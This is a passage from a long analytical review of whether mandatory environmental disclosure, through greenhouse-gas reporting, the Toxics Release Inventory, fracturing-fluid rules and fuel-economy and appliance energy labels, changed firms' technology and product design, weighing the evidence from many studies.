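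Firms in Maine or Wisconsin had less to gain from inventing cleaner boilers, because inventors sell to a national market and one state's reporting requirement does little to raise national demand. Firms there may have patented partly to impress the people watching them. Bratten and colleagues found that firms under the state requirements also had lower profitability and market value two and three years later, which fits their view that managers spent more on green research than was good for shareholders. They also cite work by Mbanyele and colleagues on 28 countries with mandatory sustainability reporting, where green patents became more numerous and better cited. The increase in the number of patents is therefore the more consistent finding, while their quality seems to vary with the setting.

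### What a 2008 start date can show

In 2008 no plant had measured anything under the federal programme, and EPA had not yet proposed a rule. Any effect on patents that year came from firms acting in anticipation, and it is hard to know what they were anticipating.

Chen and colleagues argue that the law came as a surprise. EPA had been asking for the money since 2003 without getting it, and earlier federal climate bills had failed. They also checked for effects of the financial crisis and oil prices, and their results hold even if heavy and light emitters were already on somewhat different trends.

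But a national carbon price also looked most likely in 2008 and early 2009, and it would have hit heavy emitters hardest. A difference between heavy and light emitters could therefore reflect fear of a carbon price as easily as fear of publicity. Fear of a price is the more plausible reason to hire inventors, because firms did not yet know which plants would have to report or in how much detail, and they would probably not have reorganised research around a database of unknown scope.

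The jump in patent values is hard to attribute to the spending law alone, because President Bush had signed the Energy Independence and Security Act a week earlier, on 19 December 2007. That act raised fuel-economy standards, set efficiency standards for light bulbs and required more biofuel, all of which made some low-carbon patents more valuable. The American patent office grants patents once a week, so comparing patents granted before and after the end of December barely separates the effects of the two laws.

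The hiring result also leaves open how much of the research was new. If a heavy emitter hires a battery specialist from a light emitter, the heavy emitter's patents go up and the light emitter's may go down. The comparison counts the difference as an effect of the law, though the country has no more battery specialists than before. This shift resembles what the power companies did with their emissions. It could still affect an industry's technical path if the new employer is better placed to use the specialist's invention.

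Chen and colleagues report that greenhouse-gas emissions also fell at the heavy emitters, along with sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, and take this as evidence that the patents were not merely symbolic. Some of that fall may come from errors in the emissions estimates. If a firm is in the top group because its 2005 estimate was too high, its later estimates will tend to be lower whatever it does. New patents also take years to become working equipment, so they are unlikely to explain much of the fall in factory emissions in 2012 and 2013.

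### What four states can show

The state study's advantage is that none of the four reporting duties came with a requirement to cut emissions. Its weakness is that there were only four duties, so even with many firms in the sample, anything else that happened in those states at about the same time could be mistaken for an effect of reporting. For example, three of the four states (Connecticut, Maine and New Jersey) signed an agreement in December 2005, before the study period ended, that created the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a cap-and-trade scheme that would limit emissions from power stations.

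The size of the effect is also hard to believe. An extra 0.734 patents a year is 257 percent of the average for all firms in the sample, about 0.29, and having to send plant-level figures to a state office seems unlikely to more than triple an ordinary firm's green research. Most firms file no green patents in a typical year, so a few large research companies can greatly change the average. General Electric and United Technologies, for example, both had their headquarters in Connecticut at the time.

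### Britain and European shipping

In 2013, Britain began requiring listed companies to state their total greenhouse-gas emissions in their annual reports. Tomar quotes two estimates of the resulting fall in emissions, 14 percent from Downar and colleagues (2021) and 12 percent from Jouvenot and Krueger. Both are larger than the American estimate, although much of the information was already public. Large British plants had been in the European Union's carbon market since 2005, so they were also already paying for their emissions. The British rule made the information more prominent. Bratten and colleagues note that both research teams credit pressure from investors, which suggests that investors read annual reports more than they read EPA's database.

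The fall in emissions shows little about whether technology changed. Downar and colleagues found no significant change in gross margins, the share of sales revenue left after the direct costs of production. That fits inexpensive improvements better than a costly change of process, but gross margins exclude research spending, so engineers may still have changed what they were working on.

Shipping might offer a better test. Since January 2018 the European Union has required operators of large ships that call at its ports to monitor their fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions, and it publishes the results for each ship. It did not add shipping to its carbon market until 2024. Slowing down saves fuel on any ship, so a fall in reported fuel use would not by itself show that designs had improved. But the published data also include a rating of each ship's design efficiency, which could in principle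 be used to distinguish better design from slower sailing.

However, another rule could also explain changes in ship design. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, has set efficiency standards for the design of new ships since 2013 and has tightened them in stages. Ships built after 2018 should therefore be more efficient even if European monitoring had no effect. A convincing study would have to show that owners who trade with Europe ordered ships that beat the standard by more than other owners' ships did. It would also take years, since a ship takes a couple of years to build and then sails for decades.

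### What happened to the American programme

EPA has not yet decided whether to end the reporting programme. In October 2026 it said it needed more time to consider comments on its proposal. The proposal would suspend reporting for parts of the oil and gas industry until 2034 instead of ending it, according to EPA's *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting*. Oil and gas is treated separately because Congress itself required that reporting in 2022, according to E&E News' *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*.

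The 2022 law had also put a charge on methane, based on the figures that oil and gas companies report. This was the closest the programme's data came to being used to price emissions. In March 2025 Congress overturned the rule that would have put the charge into effect, before companies had to make their first filings.

Many of the firms that have to report want the programme to survive. A coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce opposed full repeal and asked for narrower changes, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, reports that businesses told EPA the figures help them comply with foreign laws and show that American products have a low carbon intensity. This support is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' interpretation of the shifting of emissions between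 power stations as a sign that reporting is a heavy burden. The burden may have been greatest when reporting was new, or firms with favourable figures may have been more likely to write to EPA.

Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data*, describes how oil and gas companies defended the programme in public while pressing EPA to weaken a 2024 revision of its methane rules. The revision changes how companies calculate their emissions. One consultant predicted that some companies' reported methane would rise to between four and ten times its previous level, and another expected an increase of about 16 percent. The gas producer EQT has already cited the new method as one reason its reported methane rose in 2025. Such increases could occur without any extra gas escaping from wells, and a return to the old method could likewise lower reported methane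 without reducing actual emissions.

Several states are keeping or extending their own reporting rules. New York adopted one in December 2025, partly as protection against a federal repeal, and expects its first reports in June 2027. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond warns that some other states' rules refer to the federal methods without specifying a version, so those rules could stop working if EPA deletes the methods.

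Earlier studies could not settle whether firms cut emissions because they feared regulation or because they copied better methods that also saved fuel. Evidence from the next few years could, because EPA is dismantling the federal limits and firms now have much less reason to fear regulation than they did in 2012. Emissions should drift back up relative to those of similar plants abroad if fear drove the cuts, but the cuts should last if they came from better methods. Researchers will be able to tell only if the plants keep reporting.

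## What did public chemical inventories change inside factories?

Toxic chemicals should be a better test than greenhouse gases of whether disclosure leads factories to redesign their processes. A factory that cleans metal parts with a toxic solvent can often use something else, but a cement works cannot easily avoid emitting carbon dioxide. The United States has published data on factories' toxic releases since the late 1980s, and the reported total fell by almost half in the first few years. Some factories did change their processes, but much of the early fall may have had other causes. The stronger evidence of redesign comes from states that required factories to write prevention plans as well as report their releases.

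### Counting pounds

In December 1984, a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate. The leak killed an estimated 2,000 people and injured 100,000, though later estimates of the deaths are much higher. After a smaller leak in West Virginia put 150 people in hospital, Congress passed a right-to-know law in 1986. It requires factories to report each year how much of the listed toxic chemicals they release into air, water and land, and the EPA publishes the reports as the Toxics Release Inventory.

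A factory must report a chemical based on how much it uses, not how much it releases. It has to report if its staff work the equivalent of at least ten full-time jobs and it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of the chemical in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. Thresholds for mercury, dioxins and other chemicals of special concern range from 100 pounds down to a tenth of a gram, according to *TRI Reporting 2026* (2026), a guide by the consultancy ALL4. The list of reportable chemicals has grown from about 300 to more than 600. Metal mines and power stations that burn coal or oil had to start reporting in the late 1990s.

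The inventory measures releases in pounds, but a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another. Suppose a factory that releases 1,000 pounds of a mild solvent switches to one that is 20 times as toxic and releases 100 pounds of it. Its reported releases fall by 90 percent, while the toxicity-weighted total doubles from 1,000 to 2,000. Location matters too, since a release in the middle of Manhattan reaches many more people than the same release in rural Oklahoma. EPA eventually built a model that adjusts for toxicity and exposure, but for most of the early years neighbours and journalists knew only the weight of the releases.

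Yearly releases are also a poor guide to the danger that prompted the law. The chemical that killed people in Bhopal was in storage at the plant, and a factory can hold a large tank of poison while releasing almost none of it in a normal year. Other parts of the 1986 act dealt with stored chemicals.

### Why reported releases fell

Reported releases fell by 45 percent between 1988 and 1995. In *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up*, Fung and O'Rourke credit the inventory for this drop. In their account, public rankings helped campaigners target the worst polluters, giving them a reason to clean up. Researchers can't test this by comparing releases before and after the law, because nobody tracked them before 1987.

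The early figures were also unreliable. Factories could estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and could change their method from one year to the next. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui (2005) found the data "riddled with errors". Some factories, for example, reported a total smaller than the sum of its parts. The government checked samples of only about 50 plants.

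Reporting thresholds are another problem. A factory that cuts its use of a chemical from 10,500 pounds to 9,500 disappears from the data, and most users of the data then count its releases as zero. The national inventory doesn't show how often this happens, but Massachusetts records do. A 1989 state law made factories report how much of each chemical they used as well as how much they released, and invited them to explain why they had stopped reporting one. Lori Snyder (later Lori Bennear) analysed the answers in a paper in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004). Between 1990 and 1999, factories stopped reporting a chemical in 3,758 cases and gave a reason in 1,271.

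| Reason for no longer reporting a chemical | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still used it, but less than the threshold | 844 | 66% |
| Did not use it that year | 96 | 8% |
| Replaced it with another chemical | 87 | 7% |
| Stopped using it without a replacement | 60 | 5% |
| Business had declined | 31 | 2% |
| Other, most often because the state had delisted it | 153 | 12% |

Most of the answers describe a chemical that was still at the factory, and only about 12 percent describe one that the factory had replaced or eliminated.

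Snyder estimated that reporting thresholds could account for up to 40 percent of the fall in reported releases in Massachusetts. This upper bound assumes that a factory that dropped below the threshold kept releasing as much as in its last report. The true share is probably well below 40 percent, since a factory that uses less of a chemical will usually release less of it. She also found that factories close to the threshold were the most likely to drop below it, and suggested that managers might be aiming for it, though ordinary changes in production would produce the same pattern. The distortion in the data is the same in either case, and it also affects comparisons between factories. Ignoring it could put a factory in the wrong quarter of the pollution rankings up to 45 percent of the time.

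Other rules were also reducing releases in the same years. Bui studied oil refineries, which reported some of the largest reductions in toxic releases. Many of their toxic gases, such as benzene, also help form smog, which the government had been regulating since the 1970s, so a better seal on a storage tank reduces both toxic releases and smog. Refineries that spent more on controlling ordinary air pollution, and those in areas with stricter air rules, released less toxic pollution. Bui concludes that the fall in toxic releases was largely a by-product of those rules. Disclosure may still have contributed, most likely because state and local governments used the figures to regulate toxic chemicals more strictly.

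Bui also re-examined the evidence of pressure from investors. Earlier studies had found that heavy polluters' shares fell when the inventory came out, and had treated each company's fall as separate evidence. But all the figures came out on the same day, so other news that day could have moved the whole group. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant drop for oil companies.

Meanwhile, Congress moved to limit emissions through the Clean Air Act Amendments of November 1990, which listed 189 hazardous air pollutants and ordered EPA to set technology standards for the industries that emit them. Chemical companies had good warning, because President George H. W. Bush had proposed the bill in 1989 and its supporters used the inventory's first figures to argue for it. Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, calculate that chemicals covered by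 the Clean Air Act make up about half of all reported releases by weight.

The anticipation effect is hardest to rule out in EPA's 33/50 programme, which asked more than 5,000 companies to cut their releases of 17 priority chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. They reached the second target a year early, though the law did not require it. But all 17 chemicals were on the 1990 list of hazardous air pollutants, and a company that expected a binding standard had little to lose by volunteering first. Researchers who try to exclude such chemicals can easily miss some, because EPA's own data marked only two of the 17 as covered by the Clean Air Act, as Bui and Kapon found.

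National totals are still hard to interpret. In 2023, 21,669 facilities reported 3.3 billion pounds of releases, 21 percent less than ten years earlier, according to EPA. Electric utilities made the largest cuts in air releases. Some of those cuts must reflect a real change of technology, as companies closed coal plants, but cheap gas is a more obvious cause than the inventory. Power stations that burn only gas do not have to report, so a company that replaces coal with gas removes the station from the data. New reporting requirements can also raise the total. EPA notes that the 2022 increase came largely from natural gas processing plants, many of which had to report for the first time.

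### Changes at the source

Since 1991 factories have also had to report their source-reduction projects, meaning changes that reduce how much waste a factory creates. The inventory is unusual among measurement mandates because it includes some information about what engineers did. In *The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases*, Ranson, Cox and colleagues counted 370,000 projects between 1991 and 2012. On average, a project reduced releases of the chemical it targeted by 9 to 16 percent in its first year.

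Many of these projects were not redesigns. The official categories include better maintenance schedules, clearer storeroom labels and alarms on overfilled tanks. One also includes vapour recovery systems, which look more like added controls. Changes to raw materials, such as replacing one chemical with another or buying a purer grade, greatly reduced releases, while better inventory control had no detectable effect.

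For their estimate, Ranson and colleagues compared each targeted chemical first with other chemicals at the same factory, then with the same chemical at other factories in the industry. Substitution can distort the first comparison. Suppose a factory replaces some of solvent A with solvent B, so that releases of A fall from 100 pounds to 80 and releases of B rise from 100 to 110. Comparing A with B gives a fall of 30 percentage points. Comparing A with the same solvent at other factories might give the correct figure of 20 percent for A, but the factory's total releases have fallen by only 5 percent, from 200 pounds to 190.

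The study also measures what the projects achieved, but not whether disclosure caused them. A factory may replace a solvent because the new one is cheaper. The projects may also be becoming rarer. EPA counted 3,690 new ones in 2023, compared with an earlier average of nearly 17,000 a year, but the two counts may define projects differently.

New factories are another place to look for a change in technology, since their owners are not stuck with old equipment. Census Bureau records show that counties the inventory had revealed to be among the dirtiest in the country later attracted fewer new plants in polluting industries and more in clean ones. The effect was strongest in rich counties and reversed in poor ones. This looks like a change in where companies build rather than in technology, since a company that avoids a rich county can build the same dirty plant in a poorer one. Power companies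 similarly shifted emissions to plants that did not have to report.

### Three ways to make chlorine

Chlorine manufacturing is a more direct test of whether disclosure moved an industry to another technical path, because manufacturers choose among three distinct cell designs. All three pass an electric current through salt water to produce chlorine, hydrogen and caustic soda. The oldest and most hazardous uses mercury, the second uses an asbestos diaphragm, and the newest and cleanest uses a membrane.

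Snyder, Miller and Stavins (2003), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation On Technology Diffusion*, followed 51 American chlorine plants from 1976 to 2001. Membrane cells grew from less than 1 percent of the industry's capacity in 1975 to 20 percent in 2001, but only eight of the existing plants adopted them. Most of the shift came from older plants closing. Regulation contributed by reducing demand for chlorine. The Montreal Protocol phased out the ozone-destroying refrigerants made with it, and a 1998 rule restricted the chlorine compounds that paper mills could release.

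*Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, Stavins and Miller's final report on the research, reports no evidence that the inventory affected the choice of cell. Plants that had to report were no more likely to install membranes, and those with old technology were no more likely to close. With only eight adoptions, the study could have missed a modest effect. Nearly all chlorine plants were large enough to have to report, which left few non-reporting plants for comparison once the inventory began. Still, an effect strong enough to redirect the industry should have been visible.

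The rule for paper mills had a much clearer result. EPA predicted that it would cut the mills' releases of chloroform, a by-product of bleaching pulp with chlorine, by 99 percent. Gray and Shadbegian examined about 150 mills and found that releases fell by almost exactly that much. The rule also increased the mills' interest in bleaches that contain no chlorine.

### What a plan adds to a report

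A factory manager can know how much solvent escapes without knowing what to do about it. Toffel and Dowell found a sign that this know-how matters when they studied what happened after EPA lengthened the list of chemicals. They report in The Regulatory Review that factories near their company's headquarters or its other factories improved more than isolated ones. They suggest that these factories had easier access to expertise, though a company may also care more about its reputation where it has several sites.

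During the 1990s, 14 states tried to address the shortcomings of reporting by requiring factories to review how they used toxic chemicals, look for alternatives and set goals for reducing the risk. These laws required more than measurement, but they did not set limits or make factories adopt any particular process or meet any particular target.

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear 2007) compared just over 31,000 plants in states with and without planning laws. Plants under these laws were more likely to carry out source reduction, and their releases fell further. Stavins and Miller put the difference at 30 percent. Every plant was already reporting to the national inventory, so the difference, if real, is the effect of planning beyond that of reporting.

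The planning laws may not be the reason releases fell faster in the states that had them. Speir, reviewing an earlier account of the research in *Leveraging the Private Sector*, points out that these states had lower releases even before their laws took effect. The laws could still have had an effect, because Bennear compared changes in releases, not their levels. But the lower starting point suggests that these states differed from the rest in other ways, perhaps in having greener voters or stricter inspectors, which could also have made releases fall faster.

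Bui and Kapon found a smaller effect, of 11 to 15 percent, for a wider group of state prevention programmes that included training, grants, awards and fees. They followed nearly 6,500 factories for 16 years. Technical assistance worked only for chemicals that no conventional rule covered, perhaps because the law had already forced factories to look for ways to cut the others. The know-how also spread to factories in other states, mainly within industries rather than between neighbours.

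The Massachusetts law combined planning with public figures on chemical use, which makes it possible to see roughly how much of the improvement came from using less. Among factories and chemicals covered throughout 1990 to 2005, use fell by 40 percent and on-site releases by 91 percent, according to *Program assessment at the 20 year mark*. If releases had fallen only in line with use, they too would have fallen by 40 percent. Instead, for every pound used, factories released about 85 percent less than before:

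1 − (0.09 / 0.60) = 0.85

So even under a law meant to reduce the use of toxic chemicals, much of the fall in releases came from releasing a smaller share of the chemicals used. Filters, tighter processes or sending waste elsewhere can all reduce that share. The 40 percent fall in use is better evidence of changes at the source, though lower production could explain some of it. The national inventory would not have shown this fall in use.

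### Copying recipes for fracturing fluid

A gas company chooses its fracturing fluid separately for each well, while a factory may keep the same process for decades. In hydraulic fracturing, a company pumps water, sand and chemicals underground at high pressure to crack the rock and release the gas. The mix affects how much gas comes out. From about 2010, American states began requiring companies to publish the chemicals they used, mainly because of fears about drinking water. Companies objected that this would reveal trade secrets.

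For *Learning by Viewing?*, Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2021) had the full chemical recipes for wells from before public disclosure began, which is rare in research on disclosure. They also knew when the details of each later well became available to rivals. After disclosure, companies' recipes became more alike, in a pattern that suggested imitation. Companies that chose carefully whom to copy drilled more productive wells. But the most productive companies, whose ideas the others copied most, experimented less.

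Suppose, for example, that trying a new recipe costs a company $200,000 in expected lost gas, and that one trial in ten produces a recipe worth $3 million if the company can keep it secret. The expected gain is $300,000, so the trial is worthwhile. Now suppose that rivals can copy the recipe and that this halves its value to the company, perhaps because they can outbid it for the next drilling site. The expected gain falls to $150,000, less than the cost, so the company stops experimenting. If the rivals would together have gained $2.5 million from a successful recipe, the industry has given up a trial with an expected value of $400,000, twice its cost.

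Fetter and colleagues therefore see a long-run trade-off in which disclosure spreads good ideas but reduces how many are produced. This matters for technical paths because an industry can converge on the best current recipe and then improve it more slowly. The finding agrees with the evidence from state greenhouse-gas reporting, where green patents rose less at firms with more to lose from revealing their secrets.

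The companies were also copying their rivals' recipes to get more gas, while legislators wanted safer water. A recipe that produces more gas may be worse for water, so the copying doesn't show whether the fluids became less toxic. Pietro Bonetti, Christian Leuz and Giovanna Michelon studied that question in a 2023 working paper on the state mandates. They found that after the mandates, companies used fewer hazardous chemicals and had fewer spills, and the salts associated with fracturing became less concentrated in nearby surface water. They attribute the improvement to public pressure.

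This is some of the better evidence that disclosure can change what goes into a product or process, and not just how carefully people run it. It probably helped that a company can change an additive at the next well without scrapping any equipment, and that people living near a well have an obvious reason to care what is in the fluid. But companies could withhold some ingredients as trade secrets, so part of the fall in hazardous chemicals might only mean that more of them went unnamed.

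### Switching to a chemical that is not on the list

A company can also improve its figures by switching to a chemical it does not have to report. Michael Kraft, Troy Abel and Mark Stephan raise this worry in the same EPA volume as Snyder's paper. Such switches are hard to study because the replacement is missing from the data. In Massachusetts, 7 percent of the explanations for dropping a chemical were that the factory had substituted another, but the answers do not show whether the new one was safer. Bui found no sign that refineries switched away from listed inputs, though they have little choice because they have to run on crude oil.

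The switch to the solvent 1-bromopropane is a well-documented bad substitution, although reporting was only one of several possible reasons for it. Factories had long used chlorinated solvents such as trichloroethylene and methylene chloride to clean metal and thin glue, and both were on the inventory from the start. From the mid-1990s, some factories replaced them with 1-bromopropane, a related compound with bromine instead of chlorine. It was not on the inventory, and toxicologists knew much less about it. Workers who glued foam cushions with it later developed nerve damage, and in 2014 the US National Toxicology Program listed it as reasonably anticipated to cause cancer in humans.

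Binding limits probably did more than the inventory to cause the switch. In 1997 the federal workplace-safety agency cut the permitted exposure to methylene chloride from 500 parts per million to 25, and international rules had already ended most production of another common solvent because it damaged the ozone layer. A limit on a named chemical can evidently push companies towards similar chemicals, as a reporting duty can, and perhaps more strongly, because the penalties for breaking it are greater.

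Because chemicals are listed one at a time, a factory can appear to cut its toxic releases by switching to a chemical that is not yet listed. In February 2026 EPA added one more PFAS, a family of thousands of long-lasting synthetic chemicals, which brought the number of PFAS on the inventory to 206, according to EHS Today's *EPA Expands Toxic Chemical Reporting, Strengthening Transparency on PFAS Pollution* (2026). The first reports on it are due in July 2027. The delay was much longer for 1-bromopropane, which factories did not have to report until 2016. For some 20 years, a factory that switched to it from trichloroethylene would have appeared in the inventory to have eliminated a toxic release.

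## Did fuel-economy and energy labels change product design?

Unlike the greenhouse-gas database and the chemical inventory, a label shows the reported figure to buyers when they are about to make a purchase. Labels changed which appliances manufacturers offered, mostly by making energy costs more visible or giving manufacturers a grade to aim for. For cars, there is hardly any evidence that labels had an effect separate from fuel prices, taxes and limits.

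### One American law for labels and limits

The EPA started a voluntary fuel-economy label with the 1974 models. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 made the label compulsory from model year 1977. The act also set a minimum average fuel economy for the passenger cars each company sold in a year. The minimum began at 18 miles per gallon in model year 1978 and rose to 27.5 by 1985.

Compulsory labels were in force without fuel-economy limits for only one model year, 1977. A new car takes several years to design, so engineers had settled most of the 1977 models before the act passed, and they already knew the limits when they started on the next ones. General Motors, for example, had been planning smaller cars since around the time of the 1973 oil embargo. Its large cars of 1977 were among the first to carry the compulsory label, and they were several hundred pounds lighter than those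 of 1976. Because the company's plans came before the label, attributing the weight difference to the label would be a mistake.

The years when labels were voluntary are no better as a test. Petrol prices rose by more than a third between 1973 and 1974, which gave buyers reason enough to want a smaller car even without a label. The American record is consistent with labels having had a large effect or none.

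### A longer wait in Europe

The European Union had a longer gap, eleven years, between the first showroom labels and the binding limits of 2012. One stated aim of the 1999 directive that required the labels was to encourage manufacturers to make cars that use less fuel.

Only three of the 15 member states met the January 2001 deadline, and Germany and Italy were more than two years late, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 1999/94/EC relating to the availability of consumer information* (2016). Staggered dates would normally suit a difference-in-differences study, but carmakers design for the whole continent. If a label in France had led Renault to build a more efficient engine, Italians could have bought cars with that engine too, and a comparison of the two countries would have missed the effect.

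Carmakers were also under pressure from their 1998 voluntary agreement, which set a target of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre for the average new car by 2008. They missed the target, and in December 2007 the Commission proposed binding limits, which became law in 2009. The averages below are for new cars in the official test.

| Six years | What applied | Average at start and end (g/km) | Fall |
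|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 to 2001 | Voluntary agreement from 1998 | 186 to 170 | 16 |
| 2001 to 2007 | Voluntary agreement and label | 170 to 159 | 11 |
| 2007 to 2013 | Label and limits, first proposed and then binding | 159 to 127 | 32 |

Emissions fell more slowly in the six years after the label arrived than in the six years before. Cars were also getting heavier and more powerful, so the slowdown doesn't show that the label did harm. The last row makes the limits look more effective than they were, because national taxes on emissions spread in those years and a growing part of the fall appeared only in laboratory tests. Even so, these numbers suggest that the label had little effect on design.

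The European Commission's *Executive summary of the evaluation of Directive 1999/94/EC* (2016) concludes that the directive met its specific aims "to a certain extent" but does not quantify the benefits. The evaluation could not isolate the label's effect because it lacked adequate data on sales and emissions by label grade from before and after the directive, and because too many other policies had taken effect in the meantime. It relied mainly on case studies of ten countries instead. Public awareness of the information exceeded 75 percent in many countries. The label seemed to work best where a country used coloured grades and tied them to taxes, which suggests that buyers paid more attention when a poor grade also cost them money.

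Countries could also choose their own grading method. *Fragmented EU Car Labels* (2025) found that the same car gets different ratings in different countries. Some countries grade a car on its emissions alone, while others compare it with similar cars. Suppose a carmaker takes 200 kilograms out of a car and its emissions fall by 8 percent. On a scale based on emissions alone, the car moves towards a better grade. If the scale allows heavier cars to emit more, and the allowance also falls by 8 percent, the lighter design does not improve the grade. A manufacturer selling across Europe would face both scales.

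The directive also had no specific requirements for cars that don't run on petrol or diesel. Every battery car scores zero for exhaust emissions, so the figure cannot help buyers compare their efficiency. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a single label design that would add electricity use and range. That was almost 25 years after the first labels, and well after carmakers had invested heavily in electric cars under pressure from emissions limits.

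### Air conditioners in the Sears catalogue

The American law of 1975 provides a better test of labels' effect on appliances than on cars, because some appliances had to carry labels long before they faced federal efficiency standards. The law ordered labels for 13 categories of equipment. Room air conditioners and gas water heaters had to carry them by May 1980, but minimum efficiency standards for both took effect only in 1990.

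Newell and colleagues tracked what manufacturers offered by going through Sears catalogues. They recorded 735 room air conditioners from 1958 to 1993, 275 central air conditioners from 1967 to 1988, and 415 water heaters from 1962 to 1993. For each year they estimated the cheapest way to build a machine with given features. For an air conditioner, the basic equation is

ln k = α + β₁ ln f + β₂ ln c

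Here k is the cost of making the machine, f the power it draws and c its cooling capacity. The economists inferred k from the catalogue price, after adjusting for the prices of labour and materials. When α falls, every model becomes cheaper to make, whatever its efficiency. β₁ measures how the cost of making a machine changes with its power use. In 1975 it was about −0.4 for room air conditioners, so cutting a machine's power use by 10 percent added about 4 percent to its cost. The same cut added 12 percent for central air conditioners and 40 percent for water heaters.

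Overall progress, the fall in α, was large but did not respond detectably to energy prices or efficiency standards. According to the 1998 working-paper version, technological change cut the combined cost of buying and running an air conditioner by half. The direction of progress did respond for some products. When electricity became 10 percent more expensive, the extra cost of an efficient room air conditioner later fell by about a tenth. The evidence for a similar effect on central air conditioners is weaker, and there was no such effect for water heaters.

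The label's effect appears in the range of models on sale. In the table, a response of 1 means that, after energy prices changed, the average model shifted as far as a cost-conscious buyer would have wanted, and 0 means that it did not shift. The margin is one standard error.

| Product | Response before labels | Response after labels |
|---|---|---|
| Room air conditioners | 0.00 (±0.63) | 1.18 (±0.39) |
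| Gas water heaters | 0.33 (±0.53) | 0.58 (±0.28) |
| Central air conditioners | 1.39 (±0.42) | No labels in the period |

After room air conditioners began carrying energy labels, a 10 percent rise in the price of electricity eventually raised the average efficiency of the models on sale by about 9 percent, compared with almost no increase before labeling.

In this equation, the label only multiplies the effect of a change in price. If the price of electricity stays flat, the label's predicted effect is zero. If electricity becomes cheaper, the label is predicted to strengthen the shift back towards less efficient models. The study did not test whether labels also improved efficiency by themselves, because it did not allow for a separate shift when they were introduced. It supports the view that a label strengthens the effect of a price change, and it gives little reason to expect much from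 a label where nobody pays for the thing measured.

Even the amplification is less certain than it looks in the table. Newell and colleagues find that the response differs significantly from zero after labelling but not before. For room air conditioners, however, the "before" estimate is very imprecise. The gap between the two estimates is 1.17, with a standard error of about 0.74 if they are independent, and chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. For water heaters, the gap is small relative to its standard error. Newell and colleagues also date the change for water heaters to 1977, three years before the legal deadline.

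Manufacturers had efficiency limits to anticipate as well as labels. California had its own standards for air conditioners by the late 1970s, and in 1978 Congress told the Department of Energy to set national ones, though the department failed to do so for years.

Central air conditioners offer a partial check, because they faced much the same standards and expectations but had no label until 1988. If something other than the label had made the industry more responsive around 1981, central models should have become more responsive too. Newell and colleagues found only a small and insignificant increase, which supports the label as the explanation. But central models had responded strongly to prices all along, perhaps because people think harder about a bigger purchase, and that left less room for anything else to increase their response.

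The room air conditioners on sale became about 30 percent more efficient on average between 1973 and 1993. In simulations, energy prices account for about a quarter of the gain and efficiency standards for another quarter, while over 40 percent would have happened anyway. The share due to prices includes any effect the labels had by making the models on sale more responsive to energy prices. The average can also mislead, because it rises when manufacturers drop their least efficient models, even if no one designs a better one. The standards seem to have worked mainly by removing such models.

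### Just inside the grade

The American appliance label showed running costs, while the European one grades each product with a letter. Newell and Siikamäki (2013), in *Nudging Energy Efficiency Behavior*, tested different labels by asking people to choose between products. Simple information on the money saved was the most effective at guiding people to cost-effective choices. A European-style grade led them to choose substantially more efficient products, so the letter seems to influence people beyond the savings it represents.

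Letter grades give manufacturers a reason to care exactly where one grade ends and the next begins. Under the scale that applied to European washing machines from 2011 to 2021, a machine with an efficiency index of 45.9 earned the top grade, A+++, while one with an index of 46.1 earned only A++, although their energy use differed by less than half a percent.

Kesselring (2025), in *Energy labels in the European Union*, used such thresholds to measure the label's effect. Without grades, sales should vary smoothly with efficiency, since machines don't change abruptly at an index of 46. The label would therefore explain a cluster of sales just inside the threshold and a gap just outside it. Suppose that 100,000 machines would have sold at each index point without the label, but 250,000 sell at 45 and only 25,000 each at 46 and 47. The label has then moved 150,000 machines by one or two points,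 cutting their energy use by about 3 percent.

Kesselring found that sales were strongly concentrated around the thresholds, and that both manufacturers and buyers had adjusted. A new market segment also formed at the highest threshold. The concentration mostly reflects manufacturers aiming for the thresholds. A manufacturer with a machine at 47 adjusts it until it passes, then stops, because the next improvement would not earn a better letter. The new segment is stronger evidence of a change in design, because manufacturers cannot fill a nearly empty part of the market by trimming a point off existing machines. In the terms used for the other cases, the label changed the menu of products, but sales figures cannot show whether it also changed the direction of research.

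Manufacturers redesigned washing machines partly to improve their ratings on the energy label. Most of the energy in a wash goes into heating water, so a machine can save energy by washing cooler for longer. *Rescaling the energy label for washing machines* (Boyano, Espinosa and Villanueva, 2019) describes very efficient programmes that often last more than four hours. Manufacturers use them to test the machine and declare its efficiency, but consumers are reluctant to run them. Larger drums also improve the rating, because energy use per kilogram falls when the drum is full. An owner who half-fills a large machine and picks the quick wash may get little of the saving on the label.

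Kesselring found no sign that buyers paid a premium for the greener machines, apparently because competition removed it. That is good for buyers but fits poorly with the theory that disclosure helps fund research. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, a firm invests in cleaner technology so that it can charge more than its rivals. If several manufacturers reach the top grade at about the same time, the first can charge more only briefly. Manufacturers may still have to match their rivals to avoid losing sales, which would explain a quick spread of known designs better than a search for new ones.

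### Grades that are too easy or too hard

Once most products reach the top grade, an energy label stops distinguishing between them. The EU therefore returned to an A-to-G scale for several appliances in 2021, under a law that aims to leave the A grade empty at first and to keep most models out of it for at least ten years. According to the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026), 90 percent of registered washing machine models reached A within only six years of the review that set the new scale. More than 40 percent were already in the top two grades soon after the change, so the rise probably happened because regulators set the thresholds too low, rather than because of a burst of invention.

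Televisions and monitors, by contrast, have improved more slowly than the Commission expected, and a quarter of the models are in G, the lowest grade. Buyers want large, high-resolution screens, which use more electricity, and poor grades have not deterred them. Demanding grades evidently do not push an industry toward efficiency when customers care more about something else.

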